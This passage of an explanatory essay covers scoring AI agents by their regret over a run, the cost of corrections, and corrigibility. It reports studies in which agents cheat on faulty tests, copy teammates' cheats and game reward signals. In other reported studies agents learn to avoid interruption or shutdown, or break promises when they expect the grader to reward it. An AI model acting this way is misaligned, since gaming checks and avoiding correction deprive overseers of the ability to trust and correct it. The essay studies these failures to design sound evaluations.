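The agent can do better than its advisor. An advisor who chose randomly among safe actions would meet Kosoy's conditions, but an agent that always delegated to such an advisor would do poorly. The agent instead learns from the advisor which actions are safe and works out for itself which of those is best.

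If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, the bound on its regret grows like $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $H^{1/4}$. For 10,000 steps, these rates give a regret bound of 1,000 and only ten delegations. But the regret bound also grows with the number of possible worlds. With ten worlds, it is more than 30 times as large, which is too large to rule out any amount of regret over 10,000 steps. The theorem also requires a finite number of states and a finite list of worlds that includes the true one, and no one could write down such a list for an agent doing office work.

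### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop the list of possible worlds. Their agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent only has to be nearly as safe as the mentor.

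To decide when to ask, the agent has to judge whether an earlier answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalisation, which means that advice given in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $x'$ is the earlier situation and $x$ the current one, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left-hand side is the change in safety when the agent reuses the old advice instead of getting new advice. It is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the cases would have to place the two spots far apart.

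Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and learning which one gives no information about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. With $L=1$, each wrong guess adds a risk of only 0.0025% on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

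The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by the usual standards, for example one with a finite Littlestone dimension. Their algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learner proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for a similar recorded case in which the mentor chose that action.
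3. If there is none, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records the case. Otherwise it follows the learner.
4. The agent also asks at random from time to time, so that the learner keeps improving.

The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. For example, suppose the 2025 version of the algorithm runs for a million steps, one number is enough to describe each situation, and $L$ is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, for a total of at most about 3%. It asks about 32,000 questions, which is about 3% of its steps.

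These figures get much worse as situations become more complex. With three numbers to describe each situation, both the risk and the share of steps with a question rise to 18%, and with ten they rise to 53%. Describing a language-model agent's situation would surely take more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

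The 2025 paper extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. The agent now has to earn rewards as well as avoid disasters. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's total added risk is $R$ in the earlier setting, the same algorithm has a regret of at most $(T+1)R$ over $T$ steps in the new one. With a risk of about 3% and a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 of a possible million points of reward. Roughly speaking, an agent that stays almost as safe as its mentor also reaches almost the same situations, where it can earn almost the same rewards.

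### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable, especially if one person supervises many agents. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the agent abstain instead. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but risks a loss that has no limit and can grow as situations become less familiar.

One careless action can provably make expected regret infinite. This happens if very unfamiliar situations are common enough and the agent always acts on the first step, as bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying every option once. A cautious algorithm that acts only in situations close to familiar ones, and where its experience does not already show that acting is harmful, has sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution.

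Caution fails if every situation is very unfamiliar. An agent that acts even once risks losing as much reward as it could gain over the whole run, and an agent that always abstains may miss a reward of 1 on every step. The approach also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for an agent that leaves an invoice for a colleague but not for a driverless car on a motorway.

### Questions and mistakes need separate counts

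Regret alone does not measure how much help an agent needed. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices and asks the overseer about all of them. It makes no mistakes, so its regret is 0, but the overseer has done all the work. Another agent asks about 40 invoices and gets three others wrong. It asks 960 fewer questions and makes three more mistakes, so it is better if the overseer would rather accept one mistake than answer 320 questions, and worse if the overseer would rather answer the questions.

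Plaut and colleagues keep regret and the number of questions separate, and want both to grow more slowly than the length of the run. They say the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how to weight them. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does assign a penalty to each request for advice, and the agent asks only if a cautious estimate of the advice's value is at least as large as the penalty.

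This rule is nearly optimal for each decision taken alone, but it does not guarantee low regret over a run. Advice can be worth more than it seems if it helps with later decisions, and asking now may use up a request that would have been more valuable later. An overseer who knows what an hour of staff time costs can reasonably set a price, but an evaluator should publish both counts because another overseer's price may differ.

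### Measures that forgive past disasters

An evaluator can also hide a catastrophe by comparing from the wrong starting point. Suppose an agent goes to Hell on its first step and a mentor goes to Heaven, where every later step earns 1. If the evaluator compares their totals from the same starting state, the agent's regret over 1,000 steps is 999. If the evaluator instead asks on each step what the mentor would have earned from the agent's current state, the regret is 0, because nobody can earn anything in Hell.

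In their proof, Plaut and colleagues divide total regret into these two effects. Action-based regret is the immediate reward the agent loses by choosing differently from the mentor in the states it reaches. State-based regret is what it loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would have. In this example, the action-based regret is 0 and the state-based regret is 999. Ordinary regret also omits the state-based loss when an agent leaves a wrong payment in place.

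Kosoy finds the same problem in one common definition of regret for learning in episodes. In each episode, the evaluator compares the agent with the best policy but takes earlier episodes as given. An agent that fell into a trap in episode 3 has no regret in episode 4, because the best policy would be stuck in it too.

Comparing from the current state helps show whether an agent is making the best of its situation, but disasters need a separate check. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves one guarantee of each kind. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward, −L, is possible. Once it expects high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the future reward it predicts falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random, less and less often,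 to learn from the mentor's actions.

The regret guarantee compares the agent's expected future reward with the best mentor's, starting from the agent's own history. The agent falls clearly short of the mentor on only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, or about 10,000 of the first million. A fatal error would count only on the steps leading up to it, so this guarantee alone doesn't rule one out.

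The safety guarantee rules out certain fatal errors directly. If a short computer program can recognise an event and L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never cause that event before a mentor has. However, the required L doubles with every extra bit in the program.

No computer could run the agent exactly as Ebtekar and Cohen define it. They also acknowledge that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint.

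### Counting the cost of training

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced the choice between scoring the path and scoring the endpoint years before language-model agents became common. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to do a task without hitting hazards. They recommended three measurements:

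- how well the final policy does the task;
- how well the final policy meets the safety requirements;
- the average safety cost over the whole of training.

They describe the last of these, the cost rate, as a measure of regret because it covers everything the agent did. If each collision counts as a cost of 1, a robot that had 5,000 collisions during a million steps of training has a cost rate of 0.005, no matter how safe it is by the end.

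Ray and colleagues also keep safety costs separate from rewards. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* explains why with the example of a car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designers should instead choose an acceptable collision rate before training and raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

The cost rate is still an average, so one fatal crash in a million steps barely changes it unless the designers give that crash an enormous cost. A simple alternative would be to forbid any action that the agent can't reverse, but Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, it would stop an agent from paying the right supplier if the bank would never return the money.

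### Which kind of work is it?

Adding up mistakes suits work such as ranking search results, drafting letters that someone reads before sending, or preparing invoices that the firm can easily reissue, because each error does little harm and the overseer soon finds out about it. The same job becomes riskier if a thousand copies of the agent run at once, because one misunderstanding can cause a thousand errors before anyone corrects it. In Christiano's formula, the delay $k$ is a thousand times as long.

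A single mistake can be catastrophic in surgery, driving, control of a power grid, and any office task in which an agent could delete the only copy of a record. An overseer of such work needs to know the chance that the agent will finish the whole run without a catastrophe, and how often it will ask for help, rather than the sum of its mistakes.

Many agents do both kinds of work, so an overseer may have to sort individual actions instead of whole deployments. If an agent drafts payment letters and also transfers money, the overseer could add up its drafting errors but require it to get permission for large transfers.

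Testing alone is rarely enough to justify removing that permission. The total risk of a disastrous error over 1,000 transfers stays below 1% only if the risk on each transfer is below about 1 in 100,000. An evaluator would need roughly 300,000 test transfers without such an error to be 95% confident of that.

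## Is an agent with low regret a correctable agent?

An agent can have low regret because it learns quickly from corrections or because it never needed any. An overseer who wants to know how the agent will respond to the next correction has to find out which reason applies.

### Competence, correctability and corrigibility

Competence is how well an agent does the work without help. Correctability is how readily an overseer's justified correction changes the agent's behaviour, and how lasting the change is. Corrigibility is about whether the agent resists correction at all. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent:

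- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

Other researchers study only shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

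An agent that accepts every correction but repeats the mistake the next day may be corrigible, but it is barely correctable. An agent can also be correctable in its work without being corrigible, for example if it learns a tax rule from one correction but blocks attempts to switch it off.

If leaving a task unfinished counts as a loss, an agent that ignores a shutdown request and finishes the job has lower regret than one that obeys. Corrigibility therefore needs its own test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on existing benchmarks, so evaluators can test how the agent responds separately from its task score.

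### Five agents

Suppose a firm charges charities a reduced rate of tax. An agent has to prepare ten invoices, one for each of five charities and then a second for each, and an overseer corrects every wrong one. Five agents take the test:

- The expert already knows the rule.
- The quick learner gets the first invoice wrong and applies the correction to all charities.
- The patcher applies each correction only to the charity concerned.
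- The obedient agent learns as fast as the quick learner but accepts every correction, right or wrong.
- The asker checks with the overseer before sending the first invoice, then applies the answer to all charities.

Afterwards, the overseer mistakenly tells each agent that charities pay the standard rate. The firm's written policy, which the agents can look up, gives the reduced rate. The table shows how each agent might do. The third column is the feedback-specific gain, which is the number of mistakes that corrections prevented compared with the retry baseline.

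| Agent | Regret | Mistakes prevented | Response to the wrong correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Quick learner | 1 | 9 | Points out the conflict with the policy |
| Patcher | 5 | 5 | Overcharges one charity |
| Obedient agent | 1 | 9 | Overcharges all five |
| Asker | 0 | 0 | Asks which rate is right |

The expert and the asker have the same regret, although the expert has never had to use anything the overseer said. The feedback-specific gain doesn't distinguish them either. The asker's gain is 0 only because the overseer also answers questions in the baseline. If the overseer didn't answer there, the asker would get all ten baseline invoices wrong, and its gain would be 10.

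The quick learner and the obedient agent differ only in how they respond to the wrong correction. That correction harms the obedient agent more than the patcher, because an agent that generalises well also generalises mistakes. When an agent disagrees with a correction, it should point out the conflict and let the overseer decide. If it simply refused whenever it disagreed, it would also refuse when it was the one mistaken.

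### How models respond to wrong corrections

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which chemistry models were told that their first answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. When told that their answer was correct, they abandoned about 2% to 3% of their correct answers. The paper concludes that the models treated "wrong" as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence about it. However, the message gave no reasons for the models to check, and an overseer's correction usually contains more than a statement that the answer is wrong.

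In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested obedience with a game about marshmallows. In one version, a model could take one marshmallow immediately or wait for two, and the user ordered it to take one immediately. In the other, it could collect one per round for 15 rounds or wait and get three at the end, and the user ordered it to wait. In both versions, obeying lowered the model's payoff.

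Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both orders and nearly always gave the order itself as their reason. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly disobeyed both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take and obeyed the order to wait, which Bühler and colleagues interpret as being stoppable without being exploitable. But these two models waited in all 40 of their trials, and a model that always waited regardless of the order would get the same result. The orders also didn't correct a mistake, and the model's choice had no real effect. The study is better evidence that many models defer to a bare instruction than that these two are stoppable without being exploitable.

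### When prior skill does the work

Low regret implies correctability in some cases. If an agent cannot know a firm's rules in advance, it can make few mistakes only by learning from what the overseer tells it, as the halving algorithm does. The implication holds only if the agent starts out ignorant of the rules, the loss reflects the true outcome, and the agent gains nothing by avoiding correction.

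The expert already knew what to do, so its regret of 0 shows only competence. In Austin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B's perfect score with helpful labels likewise came from a prior assumption.

This problem grows as agents improve. An agent that gets two out of a hundred invoices wrong gives the overseer only two chances to see how it responds to correction, and those may be unusual cases.

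### When the loss comes from a reaction

An evaluator often can't observe the true outcome directly and uses a substitute, such as an overseer's approval or the result of an automatic test. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. It defines regret by the true reward, which the agent may never see. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

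No agent can do well in every case without some assumption about how the two rewards are related. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which good outcomes are bad and bad ones are good. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 70 of a possible 100 points in one world, it earns 30 in the other, so no agent can guarantee more than 50.

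Everitt and colleagues next made milder assumptions: only a few situations give false rewards, most situations are fairly good, and the agent can never get stuck. An agent that maximises observed reward still does very badly on some problems of this kind. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, its regret approaches 0.99 per step, where 1 is the maximum. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly, because it has no way to find out which rewards are false.

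The same paper includes a small experiment on a grid. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and another had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. Compared with an agent that always stood on the first tile, its regret per step was about −0.02 by observed reward and 0.89 by true reward. An evaluator with only the observed rewards would have concluded that Q-learning did slightly better than that agent.

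Cross-checking can solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about a situation from elsewhere, for instance from a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. If at most two sources of information are unreliable, five sources for each situation are enough, because the majority will then be right. Under these conditions, the regret per step of an agent that aims at the true reward tends to zero.

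Many developers train a second model to predict human approval and use its predictions as the reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low test error in such a reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of test data on which the reward model looks accurate and the agent trained on it still has high regret. Suppose a reward model misjudges only invoices with one unusual layout, which make up 1% of its test data. Its test error is only 1%, but if the agent learns to use that layout every time, the reward model will misjudge all of the agent's work. The paper shows that similar problems persist when developers penalise an agent for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which is a common technique.

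### Models that side with the grader

A model may learn to aim for a good verdict from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model behaves just like one that follows its developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell the two apart, they changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

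Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
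| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the researchers had tested only models that believed the grader rewards honesty, the late version would have looked more trustworthy than the early one, even though its honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. A model like this could have very low regret as measured by an overseer's verdicts and still act against the overseer's wishes whenever it expects the verdicts to favour something else. The training run included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

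A faulty check can also give an honest agent higher regret than one that cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so the agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An evaluator who used the test result as the loss would record an error for every honest agent and none for those that cheated.

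Vaid mainly studies how cheating spreads in teams whose members can see one another's work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always labelled as rejected. In a separate experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The label made some difference, because nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted. But agents could still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

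Explaining the problem reduced cheating more than giving a verdict did. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. The warning was much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the shared record, and 82% of agents still cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

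These results show that correcting one agent may not correct the others that saw the mistake, which an evaluator would miss by testing agents one at a time. They do not show how an agent responds when an overseer rejects that agent's own work, because the reviewer was rejecting a teammate's work.

### When corrections count as losses

Some systems learn from the fact that someone corrected them. *RLIF* (2023) gives a negative reward to any action that leads a person to intervene, then trains the system to make interventions rare. This method needs no other definition of success, and it is reasonable if people intervene when the system is about to go wrong. But the system can also make interventions rarer by avoiding situations in which people intervene.

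*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to prefer carrying boxes, and the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

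There is a proof that an agent can keep avoiding interruption however much it learns. The agent can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where someone interrupts it at least half the time. Given the interruptions, its best policy is never to enter the second place. The overseer then never has reason to interrupt, so an evaluator who counted interruptions would give the agent a perfect score.

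Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning computes an action's value as if the agent will make the best available choice next, even if someone is about to force it to do something else. Interruptions therefore don't bias what the agent learns in the long run, provided it still gets to explore enough. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next, including forced ones, so the agent learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa. They left open whether policy-search methods, which include the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models, can also be fixed.

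Rewarding an agent for accepting correction can be as harmful as penalising it for doing so. Soares and colleagues proved this for a shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 if it carries on working, and there is a 50% chance someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but interfering either way reduces what it earns from carrying on to 9. The table shows the agent's expected total for three possible rewards for shutting down.

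| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

A penalty of 3 for being shut down makes it worthwhile for the agent to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and a bonus of 1 makes it worthwhile to provoke them into pressing it. The agent has no reason to interfere if shutting down is worth the same as carrying on, but the designers would have to know what carrying on is worth. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal at the time met all their requirements.

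Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way around this. The agent's reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it could refuse changes to its goal without effort or penalty, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Working to block a change would then only waste effort. Hudson proved that, under certain conditions, this makes nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The experiments cover simple grid worlds and language models that were given the idea only as instructions in a prompt.

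An evaluation has the same weakness if its regret score includes a penalty for each correction and developers use that score to train or select agents. An agent can then improve its score by making fewer errors or by giving the overseer fewer chances to correct it. As Vaid notes, penalties can also teach models to conceal bad behaviour. Researchers already use regret as a training target. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), for example, extends the regret-loss of Park and colleagues to another form of regret. In such experiments, the loss comes from the problem itself and nobody intervenes, so the model has no correction to avoid, unlike an agent working under an overseer.

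### Four changes to the score

Evaluators can repair much of this by changing what they measure.

Evaluators can separate learning from prior skill by changing the target midway and measuring regret from that point. Suppose an expert agent has prepared 1,000 invoices correctly when the firm changes its rule for charities, and it then gets the next ten wrong despite a correction after each. Its error rate over the whole run is still just under 1%. But its regret since the change is 9 out of a possible 9, measured against a worker who needs one correction to learn the new rule. The new rule has to be arbitrary, or the agent might guess it.

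An agent that believes anything it hears would do very well on that test, so evaluators also need to include some deliberately wrong corrections. An agent that obeys every correction fails this part, while one that resists every correction passes it but fails when the target changes. The wrong corrections must contradict something the agent can check. Otherwise the agent has no good reason to doubt them, because an overseer is normally the authority on what the firm wants. Wrong corrections should also be rare, since an agent that often receives them would be right to trust the overseer less.

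Scoring errors against independent ground truth deals with false approval. Someone other than the overseer could check a sample of the finished invoices against the firm's records, without relying on the agent's report. This is harder for work such as drafting letters, where the overseer's opinion may be the only standard. Even then, a considered judgement made later, with more information, is better than an immediate reaction.

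Evaluators can penalize an agent for its errors but not for being corrected. Suppose a wrong invoice does 1 point of damage for each day it goes uncorrected, up to ten days, and the overseer corrects it after two.

| Scoring rule | Loss if the overseer corrects the error | Loss if nobody notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points for each correction | 3 | 0 |
| 1 point for each day the error stands | 2 | 10 |

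An agent penalized for each correction does better when nobody notices its errors, whereas one penalized for the damage does better when the overseer finds them quickly. Corrections still take up the overseer's time, but the evaluator can report that separately, as with the time spent answering questions. Penalizing damage also depends on the independent check. If both the overseer and the check miss an error, the recorded loss is 0, and the agent again has an incentive to avoid notice.

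None of this helps if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this in their own subject. In one, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that.

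## How would one build an evaluation that scores the path?

An evaluator who wants to score the path has to decide how heavily to penalize an error, what to compare the agent with, when to stop, how to deliver corrections and how many runs to do. Any of these choices can change which agent looks better.

Agents A and B each do the same 100 tasks. They have up to five attempts at a task and stop once they solve it. After each failed attempt except the fifth, an overseer corrects them. In the retry baseline, they hear only "try again" instead. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent has solved by each attempt.

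| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with corrections | 40 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 1.40 |
| A, retry only | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 2.35 |
| B, with corrections | 60 | 68 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 1.32 |
| B, retry only | 60 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 83 | 1.36 |

The last column adds up the share of tasks still unsolved after each attempt. For A with corrections, that is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.40. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and the comparator never fails, this sum is the agent's regret per task.

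A and B both have an endpoint score of 85%, and B has slightly lower regret because it starts better. But over the 100 tasks, the overseer writes 125 corrections for A, which prevent 95 errors (0.95 per task), and 117 for B, which prevent only four (0.04 per task). Typing "try again" would have worked almost as well for B.

A firm that wants the fewest errors on this kind of work immediately has a slight reason to choose B, but a firm whose rules keep changing has a much stronger reason to choose A, because A responds to what the overseer says.

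### What an error costs

Counting every error as 1 requires only judging whether each attempt is right or wrong, and it works well if the errors are similarly serious. But suppose two of A's 60 first-attempt errors deleted customer records. If each of those counts as 20 instead of 1, A's regret rises from 1.40 to 1.78, and B's lead is no longer slight.

Agents with the same error rate can differ in how often their errors are severe. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 open-weight models and used a scale from seismology to measure how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. A slope of 1 means that errors at least one grade worse are ten times rarer, and a slope of 0.5 means they are only about three times rarer. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. This count depends on the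 grader. It was based on human consensus scores, and it fell to 31 when an AI judge's scores were used alone.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, then multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity. On this scale, an agent with low-severity violations on 8% of tasks is as risky as one with high-severity violations on 2%. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. For the same reason, an evaluator should publish the worst single loss beside the regret. In the example, that loss is 20 for A and 1 for B.

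When an overseer corrects drafts by editing them, the size of the edits can serve as the loss. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the fewest tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's text into the user's version. GPT-4 wrote summaries or emails for 200 rounds, and a second copy of GPT-4 played a user with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. In the paper's method, CIPHER, the agent writes down a guess at the preference behind each edit and reuses it for similar documents. The comparator was an oracle, the same model with the true preferences in its prompt. Subtracting the oracle's total loss from a method's published total gives that method's regret.

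| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: regret | Emails: edit cost | Emails: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6,573 | 0 | 1,851 | 0 |
| CIPHER (best version for summaries) | 32,974 | 26,401 | 10,058 | 8,207 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915 | 51,342 | 26,852 | 25,001 |
| No learning | 48,269 | 41,696 | 31,103 | 29,252 |

On summaries, the method that inferred a single preference from all past edits did worse than no learning. It applied corrections to documents they weren't meant for, and the user had to undo the result. A score based only on whether the agent changed its behaviour after an edit could have counted this as success.

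Edit distance measures the effort of a correction but not the harm of the error. Inserting "not" into a contract changes about one token, while turning a paragraph into bullet points changes dozens. The result also depends on who edits. With the simulated user, CIPHER's edit distance was five times the oracle's. When three people edited a small sample of outputs, it was about twice the oracle's (211 against 98).

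Human minutes are a broader measure, because they include the time spent finding the problem. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers estimated that 15 pieces of an agent's code would need an average of 42 minutes of work each before they could be merged into a real project. Four of the 15 had passed all the automatic tests but still needed about 26 minutes each, which implies roughly 48 for the rest. A loss based on the tests would have been 0 for those four. The estimates are rough, the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is long out of date, but any agent's code could pass the tests and still need work.

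Measuring the overseer's time instead of counting errors can reverse the ranking in the example. If one of A's errors takes six minutes to correct and one of B's takes ten, the overseer spends 7.5 minutes per task correcting A and 11.7 correcting B.

Overseers also spend time checking answers that turn out to be right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and measured how many audits a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to reach a required reliability. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% required review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so the system with the slightly better score needed 96 more reviews per thousand audits. The amount of review needed depends on whether the overseer can tell which answers to check.

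With this approach, the evaluator also doesn't have to decide how many minutes an error is worth. The firm sets the reliability it needs, and the evaluator compares how many minutes each agent requires at that level.

### Whom to compare the agent with

Using the same comparator for both agents preserves their order, but the choice of comparator changes the size of their regrets. Perfect play is the simplest choice because it needs no measurement, but it counts unavoidable errors as regret. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks depend on house rules that a newcomer could not know. A worker who learned each rule from one correction would fail only the first attempt at each of those 30 tasks. Measured against that worker, A's regret falls to 1.10 and B's to 1.02.

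This "best achievable" comparator is fairer to a learner and suits an evaluation of how well agents take correction. But the evaluator has to know what each correction made it possible to learn. An evaluator can easily work this out for a puzzle with ten options per step, but would largely be guessing if the correction were a vague comment on a letter.

Comparing an agent with a person makes sense if a person would otherwise do the work, but the baseline depends on how much practice that person has had. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets its baseline using people who are seeing a game for the first time. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) counts the steps of people who have practised the task, after their runs have been cleaned up, and treats the result as an efficient reference that isn't proven optimal. A newcomer is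 the better comparator if the agent has to learn the job, while a practised worker is better if the agent is about to replace somebody.

The person should also have the same information and tools as the agent. ARC Prize gave people and AI systems the same instructions and list of available actions. When it later let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the games, ARC Prize warned that the human players had not been able to do this, so the result measures the model and its tools together.

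A mentor whose standard the firm already trusts is a natural comparator. Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, and an agent that does exactly as well as a careless mentor has a regret of 0. An evaluator who uses a mentor should therefore publish the mentor's losses.

The ranking can change if each agent has its own comparator. Gao and colleagues built their oracle from the same model as the agent so that the model's general ability would not affect the comparison. Suppose the evaluator of A and B writes out all the house rules and gives them to a fresh copy of each agent. A's copy makes 0.30 errors per task and B's copy makes 1.10. Against these copies, A's regret is 1.10 and B's is 0.22. B has the lower regret because even full information would barely help it. Most of its errors are not caused by ignorance of the rules, so its overseer should not expect corrections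 to fix them.

Gao and colleagues could build an oracle because they had invented the user's preferences, but real users often cannot list theirs. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines regret on edit costs without such a list. It compares the agent with an optimal policy, which minimises the edit cost plus a penalty for departing from the original model. An agent can match this policy and have no regret even though another policy would need fewer edits. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the policy used for comparison, even when the loss is clear.

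### When to stop, and what to do with unsolved tasks

Endpoint scores also depend on the horizon. In the example, B leads by 20 points after one attempt, A leads after two, three and four, and they tie after five. B has lower regret at each of these horizons, although the gap shrinks from 0.20 errors per task to 0.08.

A sensible horizon is the number of corrections an overseer would give before taking over. The evaluator also needs later tasks to find out whether lessons last. Suppose A remembers its corrections and has solved 70, 80, 85, 85 and 85% of a second batch of similar tasks after one to five attempts, while B forgets everything and repeats its results from the first batch. A makes 0.95 errors per task on the second batch. Adding the scores for the two batches gives 2.35 for A and 2.64 for B, so including the later tasks reverses the ranking.

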